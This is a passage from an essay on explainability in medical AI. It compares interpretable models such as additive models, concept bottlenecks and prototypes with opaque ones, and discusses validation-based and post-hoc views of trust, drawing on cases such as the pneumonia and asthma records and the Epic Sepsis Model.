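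Rudin expects that a model simple enough to read can often be about as accurate as a more complex one. A limited set of patient records usually leaves room for many models that are almost equally accurate but calculate in different ways. She calls these models a Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably includes a readable model. This is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular disease.

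### Reading a risk off an additive model

A generalised additive model adds up contributions, as the Centor score does, but the contribution of each finding can follow a curve. The version with a few pairwise terms has this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of the outcome, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. β₀ is the starting value for an average patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one finding, such as age, into points. Each fᵢⱼ gives points for a pair of interacting findings, and a designer can print it as a coloured grid.

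Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict which of them would die. The training procedure first fits a curve for each of the 46 findings, then searches the remaining errors for pairs of findings that would improve the prediction. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 terms. Modern versions of the method build each curve from many small corrections. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a procedure that fits a small tree to the errors using one finding, updates the errors, moves on to the next finding, and repeats the whole list many times.

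Take an imaginary woman of 86 with a temperature of 41.5 °C. The first three numbers below are approximate values from the published model, and the last two are invented:

- starting value: −2.20
- age 86: +0.35
- temperature 41.5 °C: +1.00
- age and breathing rate together: +0.10
- the other 53 terms: −0.25

The total is −1.00, which the formula from the hospital-record example converts into a risk of 27%. If a normal temperature contributed nothing, the same woman without the fever would have a total of −2.00 and a risk of 12%. Unlike a feature attribution, this list contains the numbers that the model added, so a clinician who sees all 56 has a complete explanation.

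The pairs allow for some interactions. In the pneumonia model, the extra risk from cancer is highest in the youngest adults, while in patients without cancer the risk rises with age. That pattern requires one grid for age and cancer together, because two separate curves could not represent it. The model still cannot represent an interaction among three or more findings.

### Pneumonia and asthma

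The pneumonia records came from a large American project in the mid-1990s to estimate each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds a weighted contribution for each finding. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

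Another method in the project learned if–then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A programme that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without that treatment.

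The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma entry, but they rejected the networks because they could not find out what else needed correcting. A network might, for instance, have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more intensive care. The team chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

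Two decades later, the additive model learned from one of the old datasets that asthma lowers the risk, but this time the pattern had its own graph. An expert can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other 55 terms. Caruana and colleagues also found that the model assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and they suspected the same cause. The 1990s researchers had missed these patterns. Caruana's conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, explains that the old rule learner had not produced a rule about chest pain, although the neural network had probably learned the pattern.

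The graph for heart rate showed a different problem. No patient in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because staff had entered a zero for every rate they considered normal. A clinician who entered a true rate of 80 would have been using a part of the curve that was not based on any data.

The case is good evidence that a readable model helps experts find dangerous patterns, but the experts still have to know what the patterns mean. Caruana (2022) notes that the unedited model is right for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the usual care. Only someone who knows that asthma patients received intensive care can see that the model is wrong for deciding on treatment. The data also can't supply the corrected value for asthma, since they include few asthma patients who went without that care. Caruana and colleagues edited a model in a study and do not report that any hospital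 used it.

### Designs for images

An additive model with a curve for every pixel would be useless to a doctor, so images need other designs. A concept bottleneck model divides the work into two steps:

1. A neural network examines the image and gives a score to each of a short list of clinical signs that doctors have chosen in advance.
2. A simple model, often a weighted sum, calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone.

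*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to knee X-rays. The network scored ten signs, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second step used the scores to grade the arthritis. Radiologists had already graded the same signs on the training images, and this grading is the method's main expense.

A version for sore throats might start from −2 and add 3 × pus, 1 × swollen tonsils and 1 × redness. If a photograph scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for these signs, the total is 1.7 and the probability of strep is 85%. If the clinician examines the throat and finds no pus, she can set the pus score to zero, and the probability drops to 27%. With an ordinary image classifier, she could only reject the whole result. But the network that scores the signs is still opaque. Its pus score might be based on the wooden spatula in the photograph. The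 explanation is therefore faithful about how the signs led to the diagnosis, but not about how the programme found the signs.

Prototype models explain a diagnosis by comparing the new case with earlier ones. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, named their design "This Looks Like That". During training, the network selects small parts of the training images that are typical of each class and stores them as prototypes. Given a new image, it measures how closely some part of the image resembles each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for each class. In Rudin's example, the programme matches a sparrow's head, throat and feathers with stored pictures of the same species. Barnett and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to breast masses on mammograms.

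The comparisons on the screen produced the answer, so Rudin does not count them as post-hoc. However, a neural network calculates the similarities. A radiologist can see which earlier case counted and by how much, but not why the network rated the two cases as similar. She might assume that two patches match because both masses have a ragged edge, when the network responded to the brightness of the surrounding tissue.

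### How much accuracy transparency costs

For medical records in the form of a table, the cost has often been small. Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset, where the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These were the AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
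| Additive model, single findings only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The table omits the neural network from the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression on the same pneumonia data by about 0.02. The additive model beat logistic regression by 0.014.

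Newer results depend more on the dataset. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compared additive models with a neural network and with XGBoost, a popular opaque method that combines many decision trees. In predicting diabetes from 70,692 people's health survey answers, the additive model with pairs of features reached an AUC of 0.831, and neither opaque model exceeded 0.824. In predicting hourly bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour presumably depends on the type of day, the typical error was 100 for an additive model of single features, 49 with pairs and 41 for the better opaque model. Koike ran XGBoost on its default settings, so tuning might have improved it.

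Defenders of additive models usually claim that these models match XGBoost, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) does. XGBoost is no longer a demanding standard. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that rates methods for tabular data by how often they beat one another, as chess ratings do for players. When the benchmark was introduced, its top method led a tuned XGBoost by 123 points, which corresponds to winning on about two datasets in three. In the October 2026 ratings that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, XGBoost ranked 36th of 99 methods. TabFM, a Google model ranked sixth, led it by 422 points and would be expected to win on about 92% of datasets.

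TabFM is one of a new group of opaque models trained in advance on a huge number of other tables. If additive models still perform as well as XGBoost, they have fallen behind this group on the benchmark's 51 datasets. But the ratings are based on wins regardless of margin, and many wins may be narrow. The datasets also come from many fields, so a hospital would need to repeat the comparison on its own records.

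Rudin replies that such contests keep the data fixed, whereas people on a real project can use a readable model to find and correct faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and improving the data made a bigger difference. The heart-rate graph suggests that the same could happen in medicine. It doesn't show that an additive model would overtake TabFM, since a team could use a readable model to find the faults and then train an opaque one on the corrected records.

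For images, Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have brought large gains in accuracy, but argues that designers can make them partly transparent without losing those gains. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, repeat the claim even for the hardest image benchmarks. The best-known results are more mixed:

- On photographs of 200 bird species, adding prototypes to several standard networks changed their accuracy by anything from a small gain to a loss of 3.5 percentage points.
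- On the knee X-rays, the concept bottleneck was slightly *better* than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 grades against 0.44.
- On the bird photographs, the ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time. The bottleneck was wrong 19.9% of the time when both steps trained together, and about 24% when they trained separately.

A loss of 3.5 points would mean 35 more errors in every 1,000 scans, which few radiologists would call negligible. The knee result, which is the medical one, is more encouraging. For knee grading, doctors already had a short list of signs that covers most of what matters. These studies also compared each transparent design with an opaque network of a similar kind, so they don't show how the design would perform against a larger network trained on many more scans.

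Not all supporters insist on a transparent model when it is less accurate. In *Beyond Explainability*, a 2026 essay on clinical AI, Hackstadt prefers transparent models when there is little or no difference in accuracy, and would give hospitals both transparent and opaque models when the difference is larger. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the opposing argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

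### When the named signs are not the real basis

Concept bottleneck models have a weakness that researchers call leakage. The network passes on a score for each sign, such as 0.95 or 0.55, rather than a plain yes or no, and the exact score can carry information about something other than the sign. Suppose the throat programme gives pus a score of 0.95 when there is a spatula in the photograph and 0.55 when there is not. The screen shows "pus: present" in both cases. If the other signs are the same, the probability of strep is 86% with the spatula and 66% without it. The clinician sees identical reasons for the two results, even though the spatula accounts for the whole difference between them.

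Training both steps together encourages leakage, because the network improves the final diagnosis by fitting extra information into the scores. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that the scores carry information beyond the named signs, and that the obvious remedies only partly prevent leakage.

One remedy is to train the network only to match the doctors' labels, and another is to round each score to yes or no before the second step. Rounding would give the two throat photographs the same result. Either remedy may reduce accuracy, since a list of signs seldom includes everything relevant in an image. In the bird experiment, separate training raised the error from about 20% to 24%. The joint model could have gained some of its extra accuracy through leakage, although separate training can also do worse because the second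 step never learns to allow for the network's mistakes. An ablation test on the spatula would reveal the leakage directly, because the score for pus would change.

### When there are too many terms to read

Additive models do not leak in this way, but they can grow too large for anyone to read. The model for predicting returns to hospital used 3,956 features and had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues show the top six terms for each of three patients, and admit that six terms cannot give a full explanation.

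For one patient, the model predicted a 93% chance of returning to hospital. The six largest contributions, four of which counted earlier hospital stays over different periods, add up to 1.49. Moving from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% requires a rise of about 4.95 in the total, so the six terms account for only about 30% of it. Each number is exact, but a clinician who read only those six would be in much the same position as one who read the five findings from the imaginary hospital record. Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms often matter for a given patient, which is still a lot to read on a ward round.

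Koike makes a related complaint about the shape of the terms. Additive models often learn jagged curves and irregular grids that nobody can compare with medical knowledge. His alternative allows each pair of features only a single smooth hill or valley, and limits the model to 15 of them. On the diabetes data it was almost as accurate as the additive model with pairs, with an AUC of 0.824 against 0.831. On the bicycle data the error rose from 49 to 66. A designer can therefore choose a more readable model, but it will sometimes be less accurate.

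*No silver bullet: interpretable ML models must be explained* objects that there is no rigorous definition of an interpretable model and that a widely accepted one is unlikely. Rudin agrees that no single definition could suit every field, and would let each field set its own. That is reasonable for a research team working with its own doctors, but harder for a regulator enforcing her proposed ban, because a company could argue that a model with 4,456 terms is transparent and a rival could argue that it is not.

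### Grote's different reason for the same preference

The philosopher Thomas Grote examines the preference for simple models in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023). He compares three responses to opaque medical models: explaining them after the fact, relying on evidence that they are accurate, and designing models to be interpretable. He finds the third the most promising, but he disagrees that opacity is a fault in itself. He considers it a problem in so far as it may prevent a programme from working on new groups of patients, or prevent clinicians and programmes from making good decisions together.

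Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must differ from the model somewhere. On this account, she would also have to show that the difference makes one of those outcomes worse, and that a transparent model does better. The asthma case supports her on new patients, because the readable model revealed a pattern that would have failed as soon as hospitals changed whom they admitted. It provides no evidence about joint decisions, since no clinician in that study used the model to treat patients.

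## The view that tested accuracy matters more than explanation

Some critics agree with Rudin about the faults of post-hoc explanations but would keep the opaque model and demand better proof that it works. Holm, who argues against them, calls their position the Validation View. On this view, clinicians are justified in using a programme's output if the programme has passed the tests that medicine sets for drugs and devices.

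Blackman and Veerapen (2025) review the arguments on both sides in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. The 34 papers they read show no consensus and no trend over time. They name the philosopher Alex John London, who set out his case in 2019, as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

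Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that medicine is right to accept such treatments, because its knowledge of causes is patchy and a careful trial is often more reliable than the theory behind the treatment. Relying on theory has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually proved them wrong. Any of those surgeons could have explained their reasoning faithfully, even though the theory behind it was mistaken.

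London concludes that hospitals should not give up accuracy for explainability where doctors know little about the causes of a disease. A less accurate programme leads to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

London also disputes the usual lesson of the pneumonia records, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Like Caruana, he accepts that the pattern was accurate for predicting deaths under usual care but wrong for deciding whom to admit. He adds that the problem went beyond asthma, because every outcome in the records depended partly on treatment. He proposes that developers state which decision a programme is for, test it on that decision and discourage other uses, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

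That requirement would have kept hospitals from using the pneumonia model to decide admissions. But the researchers in the 1990s recognised the danger because they could read the model's rule about asthma. They would not have noticed it from an accuracy figure based on the same records, and a trial could have exposed it only by sending some asthma patients home.

### Reliability as a reason for belief

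Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the view a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. They argue that a clinician is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. In their imaginary example, staff are justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose a programme calculates if the programme is reliable.

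They judge reliability by four indicators, which Durán and Formanek had proposed for computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the programme's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of, for example, a poor simplification.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** This covers what has worked, and what has not, in designing, coding and running such programmes.
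- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists assess the results. Durán and Jongsma give this indicator the most attention, because medicine depends so heavily on expert judgement.

They also argue that post-hoc explanations cannot solve the problem of opacity. If a second programme draws a heat map to explain the first, the clinician has to trust the second programme, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against relying on the heat map alone, but it doesn't apply to an ablation test, which needs no second programme.

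Durán and Jongsma are closer to the supporters of explanation than they first appear. They say that reliabilism does not require transparency, but they later propose transparency as a fifth indicator of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient. They do not say how it would combine with the other four.

They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. If a programme warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the warning and put safety first, but they disagree about which risk is worse, and a more reliable programme would not settle that.

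### The case against explaining individual results

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object mainly to explanations of individual results. They think current methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more transparent, more trustworthy or less biased. According to Holm, one reason is that a heat map shows only which area of the image mattered, so a clinician tends to assume that the programme used the feature she would have used herself.

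Ghassemi and her co-authors ask instead for rigorous validation, both internal (on patients from the same source as the training data) and external (on patients from elsewhere). Holm reports that they want developers to test programmes on as many different populations as possible, and to show that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Like Rudin, they object mainly to simple models that imitate an opaque one. They call the result "ersatz understanding", because clinicians wrongly believe they understand the programme better. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation, and a post-hoc rationale may mislead people investigating a medical error. If the law required explanations, makers would have to prefer models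 that are easier to imitate, which could reduce accuracy in image recognition or genetics.

They would rather have regulators require well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk programmes, to measure how a programme performs in the hands of its intended users. When they wrote, most medical AI devices in the United States had reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. New drugs face much more demanding tests, so the comparison with drugs justifies fewer of the programmes in use than its supporters might like.

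Babic and colleagues also suggest letting clinicians vary the inputs and see how the output changes, mainly to build trust. But deleting the fever from a record and seeing how the estimated risk changes is an ablation test, so this proposal also provides a limited but faithful explanation.

They make one exception, for rationing. If a programme's estimate of kidney damage determines who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would use a transparent model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear reasons and procedures that people can know in advance.

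### Hinton's surgeon

In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked readers on Twitter to suppose they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. One was an AI that could not explain how it worked but had a 90% cure rate, and the other was a human with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Few patients would, but a sensible answer depends on how somebody measured the two rates. Imagine that each surgeon has treated 1,000 patients:

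| | Early cancer | Advanced cancer | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 855 of 900 cured (95%) | 45 of 100 cured (45%) | 900 of 1,000 cured (90%) |
| Human surgeon | 490 of 500 cured (98%) | 310 of 500 cured (62%) | 800 of 1,000 cured (80%) |

The human surgeon does better with both early and advanced cancers. The AI surgeon has the higher overall rate only because it treated mostly early cancers. A trial that assigned patients to the surgeons at random would prevent this distortion. The AI's 90% rate would then be a good reason to choose it without an explanation, provided your cancer and hospital resembled those in the trial.

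A diagnostic programme also differs from a surgeon, because its output helps a patient only through what the clinician does with it. A less accurate programme that clinicians interpret correctly could do more good than a more accurate one that they misread or ignore. A trial of clinicians using the programme would measure this effect, but comparing its outputs with confirmed diagnoses would not.

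### From an average to one patient

A doctor who prescribes a drug relies on the average effect estimated in a trial and then watches how the patient responds. A diagnostic programme instead gives a result for one patient, about whom the clinician may already have a different opinion.

Suppose a programme is right about 90% of patients and a clinician about 80%. The diagnosis is a simple yes or no, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

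- programme right, clinician wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all patients
- clinician right, programme wrong: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of all patients

The programme is therefore right in 18 out of 26 disagreements, or 69%. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a clinician who knows only the accuracy figures should defer to the programme every time, and she will be wrong in 31% of the disagreements. She can do better only with information that helps her recognise those cases. A faithful explanation might provide it, but so might a table showing the programme's accuracy for different kinds of patient. For example, a programme with 90% accuracy overall could be 94% accurate in 900 patients and 54% accurate in another 100.

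The comparison with drugs has another weakness. Human bodies are much the same from one hospital to the next, but the images and records a classifier works on depend on each hospital's equipment and habits. The throat-photograph programme, for example, would fail at a clinic without wooden spatulas. Doctors can expect aspirin to relieve pain in another town without knowing how it works, but they can't expect a classifier to work there until somebody finds out what it relies on or tests it again there.

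### Accuracy at a new hospital

Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that reliability varies between institutions. They give the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates the probability that a patient has sepsis. Epic, an American health-records software company, supplied it to hundreds of hospitals and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where the AUC was only 0.63. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which patients had sepsis. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis.

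The change of hospital may not account for the whole difference, because the Michigan researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis, whereas the developer had relied partly on billing codes. But a flawed original measurement is also a serious problem for anyone relying on measured accuracy.

It's not clear that explanations would have helped. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review of AI for cancer scans, observes that people often use post-hoc explanations to restore confidence when a model becomes unstable in use, although the explanations can themselves be unstable and unfaithful. The Michigan researchers found the problem without needing explanations, by comparing the model's alerts with what happened to the patients.

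Supporters of validation can therefore reply that every hospital should test a programme on its own patients before using it. The hospital can run the programme on old records with confirmed diagnoses and count the mistakes. The result is less precise when few of those patients have the disease. If a programme detects 90% of cases among 200 patients with the disease, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. With 20 such patients, it is about 13 points. A small hospital would have to pool records with other hospitals to check a programme's accuracy for a rare disease.

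The hospital also has to keep checking the programme's accuracy, because its equipment, patients and record-keeping change. Missed cases are the hardest errors to find, because a patient the programme wrongly clears may never have the test that would reveal the mistake.

A programme can also indicate uncertainty by giving a probability, or by giving no answer when a case is unlike its training data. The probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 70 of every 100 patients given a 70% chance of disease have it. Calibration can fail at a new site even when the programme detects the disease just as well, because the disease may be more or less common there. Suppose the programme detects 90% of cases and clears 90% of patients without the disease. A positive result then means a 79% chance of disease in a clinic where 30% of patients have it, but a 32% chance in a clinic where 5% do.

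*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) objects that rigorous clinical validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of AI, and defends explanation as the main tool for preventing this. Measurement was enough to reveal the failure at Michigan, but developers also need to know what went wrong before they can repair a programme. Explanation methods have helped some of them find shortcuts that their programmes had learned.

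### Whether explainability is necessary

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that none of the arguments made so far shows explainability to be necessary, provided a clinician makes the decision and uses everything else she knows about the patient. But they think fundamental rights and fair procedure rule out opaque programmes that decide on their own.

Their mathematical argument is that the explainable algorithms for a task are a subset of all the algorithms for it, so the best explainable one can at most equal the best overall. This is true, but a development team may never find the best possible algorithms. The argument is also consistent with explainability causing no loss of accuracy. On the pneumonia data, the readable additive model with pairs did slightly better than the two opaque models that Caruana and colleagues tested alongside it. Nor does the argument apply to a post-hoc explanation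 that leaves the original model unchanged.

Their other arguments compare opaque AI with ordinary medicine. Doctors diagnose idiopathic illnesses, whose cause nobody knows, and make some diagnoses by ruling out everything else. They also follow clinical guidelines, although about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Durán and Jongsma compare opaque AI with MRI scanners, but Blackman and Veerapen prefer the comparison with guidelines because the radiologists who interpret MRI scans understand the physics.

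A doctor's ignorance in these comparisons differs from her ignorance about an opaque classifier. A doctor who diagnoses an idiopathic illness does not know its cause, but she can say which findings led her to the diagnosis. A guideline without good evidence still states its conditions, so she can check whether they apply to her patient. With an opaque classifier, she cannot say which findings led to the result, and she has no stated conditions to check.

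Blackman and Veerapen also suggest that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data. If the developers trained a programme only on adults under 60, she would know to be careful with an 86-year-old. But she would not discover the spatula shortcut this way, because a table of ages and ethnic groups would not show it.

Their conclusion depends on clinicians having the time and willingness to question the output. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a health forum post, summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint in which Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure and automation bias often reduce human oversight to cursory approval. Where that happens, a programme that officially only advises differs little from the autonomous kind that Blackman and Veerapen reject.

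Pierce and colleagues separate the needs of present and future patients, according to *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, an editorial summarising their article. They consider accuracy sufficient for everyday decisions, and think the best reason to require scientific or causal explanations is that these could improve later care.

### What clinicians still have to know

A clinician who does without explanations of individual results needs a good deal of other information. Durán and Jongsma want clinicians to know a programme's limitations and to be able to discuss its implications with patients, though not to explain the algorithm. To rely on tested accuracy, a clinician should know at least:

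- the decision for which the developers tested the programme, and any likely uses they did not test;
- who the test patients were and how the testers confirmed their diagnoses;
- whether patients did better in a trial than they did with the usual care;
- how often the programme misses the disease and how often it raises a false alarm, for different groups of patients and preferably at her own hospital;
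- how certain the programme is about this patient, and whether its stated probabilities have proved accurate;
- when the hospital last checked its accuracy, and in what conditions it is known to fail.

Most of this can go in a manual, with a short summary on the screen. For a sore throat, the summary might read: "Strep likely. Of the last 400 patients at this clinic with this result, 312 had a positive culture. Not tested in children under five." A clinician can use this and tell an adult patient that about 78% of people with the same result had the infection. If the patient asks which signs point to strep in her own case, the clinician has to examine her throat.

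## The view that an approximate explanation can be adequate

Rudin and the defenders of validation want hospitals to use different programmes, but they have similar doubts about post-hoc explanations, which only approximate what an opaque model does and so may mislead clinicians. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) accept that these explanations are approximate, but think they can still improve a clinician's "functional understanding" of a programme, make the clinician and the programme more accurate together, and help the clinician to justify her decisions.

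They do not think explanations solve every problem of opacity, and they also want careful training for clinicians and monitoring of programmes after sale. On the claim about accuracy, which only trials can settle, they cite a trial by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps helped radiologists. The other two claims depend on what an approximate explanation gets right.

### Predicting what the programme will do

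A clinician has functional understanding of a programme if she can predict how its output will change when an input changes, even if she does not know the calculation in between. Most people understand a thermostat this way.

Suppose an opaque programme estimates the risk of pneumonia, and its screen displays the explanation "each degree of fever above 37 °C adds about 6 percentage points". An engineer checks this by entering the same imaginary patient with five different temperatures:

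| Temperature | Programme's output | Prediction from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 37 °C | 10% | 10% |
| 38 °C | 15% | 16% |
| 39 °C | 22% | 22% |
| 40 °C | 28% | 28% |
| 41 °C | 19% | 34% |

The explanation of 6 points per degree predicts the programme's output to within one point up to 40 °C, even though the programme contains no such rule and may reach its figures through millions of small steps. The explanation fails badly at 41 °C, so the screen should also state that the rule applies only up to 40 °C.

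This explanation has to be faithful about how the output depends on temperature, even though it doesn't reproduce the programme's calculation. A clinician who believed the explanation "pus on the left tonsil" would have no functional understanding of the throat-photograph programme, because she would wrongly expect the output to drop sharply without the pus. So only explanations that would at least roughly pass an ablation test provide the benefit that Hatherley and colleagues describe.

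Developers who want to claim that their explanations give functional understanding have to test them on altered records as well as real ones. An explanation can match the programme's outputs on ordinary patients and still be wrong about which inputs the programme uses. Fever and a fast pulse usually occur together, so an explanation based on fever could match most outputs of a programme that used only the pulse. If a patient then took paracetamol and her temperature fell while her pulse stayed high, a clinician who trusted the explanation would expect the programme to report a lower risk, but its output would not change.

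Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict such changes. Participants worked with non-medical predictions, about reoffending and types of forest cover, and the explanations helped mainly with reoffending, which participants already knew something about. That is mildly encouraging for clinicians, who know a lot about the findings in a medical explanation, but clinicians themselves still need to be tested.

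### Useful falsehoods

Hatherley and colleagues draw a comparison with science, which often relies on descriptions that are not strictly true. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but nobody would deny that the engineer understands the collapse. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". Páez also uses the example of a subway map, which distorts distances and the routes of the tunnels but must show the right lines, stations and connections. *Understanding idealization and explainable AI* defends LIME, the feature attribution method that alters inputs around one output, on the similar ground that it works like an idealised scientific model, except that its subject is another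 model.

The map works partly because passengers know what it distorts, so they use it to change trains and not to estimate walking distances. A clinician looking at a heat map usually doesn't know what it distorts, and cannot tell whether the method has simplified something trivial or left out the deciding feature. Páez accepts this, and his first requirement is that simplified models should be as faithful as possible to the original and "absolutely transparent about their limitations". The table of temperatures above would meet the transparency requirement if the clinician could see it.

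Although Hatherley and colleagues quote Páez in support, he thinks functional understanding is too limited. Someone who aims only for that, he says, is trusting the programme like an oracle. He gives several reasons:

- Changing a few inputs and watching the output gives only a weak basis for predicting what will happen with other inputs.
- A pattern that held in past data may not hold in future data, and a user who knows only which inputs go with which outputs cannot tell whether the programme has learned such a pattern.
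- After an unexpected and harmful decision, nobody can assign responsibility without knowing why the model produced it.

Páez would rather give users a simplified model of the whole programme, such as a short decision tree. Users would learn more from this than from a single explanation, but it is the kind of imitation that Rudin objects to, and it could also fail on new kinds of patient. Páez's first objection is less serious for a developer than for a clinician, because a developer can run the programme on many thousands of altered records.

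### Explanations that deliberately depart from the reasoning

The idea of building an explanation separately is older than today's opaque models. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected that the usual explanation was little more than a trace of the programme's steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. They treated explanation as a problem of its own, using a separate process that started from the conclusion, reorganised the line of reasoning and added knowledge of the subject to support the result.

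The medical reasons that Clancey added to MYCIN's meningitis rules show what a user might gain from a reconstructed explanation. For the rule about alcoholism, such an explanation could leave out the dead ends and supply the missing step about the lungs. A doctor would find this easier to follow and check against her own knowledge than a replay of the programme's steps.

The designer of a rule-based system can read its reasoning, so she can decide how far an explanation may depart from it. For instance, she could require the explanation to keep every finding that MYCIN had used and allow it to add only connecting steps. An opaque classifier has no readable steps, so a designer cannot limit a second programme's explanation in this way. The clinician may still learn some medicine from the explanation, but its quality is not evidence that the classifier is right.

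### Justifying a decision

A good justification for a decision need not be the reason that caused it. Hatherley and colleagues illustrate this with a manager who rejects an improvement to the company's equipment because he fears for his own job, but says that there is no money. If that is true, he has given a good justification. They admit that such justifications are an unreliable guide to behaviour, because he would still refuse if money became available.

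A clinician can cite pus as a reason for a strep test even if the programme ignored the pus, but she can't use that reason to predict what the programme will do with the next patient. Hatherley and colleagues would therefore supplement post-hoc explanations with what Theunissen and Browning call "institutional explanations", which cover, for example, how the company designed the programme, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with clinicians. A defender of validation would want much the same facts.

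Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, combines the two approaches more explicitly. She wants developers to test a programme on past cases and then in real clinical use, with a randomised trial. She also suggests a pilot phase in which staff assess the outputs without acting on them. She thinks an approximate explanation is sufficient for a programme that has passed testing, if it helps the physician and patient decide together.

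Gerdes thinks an explanation is unnecessary where little is at stake. Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg University Hospital in Copenhagen uses an opaque programme to sort patients whom their general practitioners have referred for an MRI scan of the knee. If the programme finds no osteoarthritis, the patient has the scan immediately. If it finds osteoarthritis, the patient goes for further consultations, because Danish guidelines do not approve a scan in that case. The programme decides on its own, and staff review its decisions afterwards. They have to look for exceptions it cannot recognise, such as a patient with osteoarthritis who has also broken a leg. Gerdes thinks the radiologists need to know how the developers trained and tested the programme and that somebody monitors it, but not why it gave a particular knee a particular score. She thinks a physician does need an explanation in Bjerring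 and Busch's example of a programme that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts.

Gerdes's combination protects patients better from an inaccurate programme than from a misleading explanation, because a programme could pass a trial even if its explanations regularly named the wrong findings. To test the explanations, researchers would have to run ablation tests or compare clinicians who see the explanations with clinicians who don't. Gerdes requires explanations when the stakes are high, where an unfaithful one could do the most harm, but sets no standard for how faithful they must be.

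### How well people explain themselves

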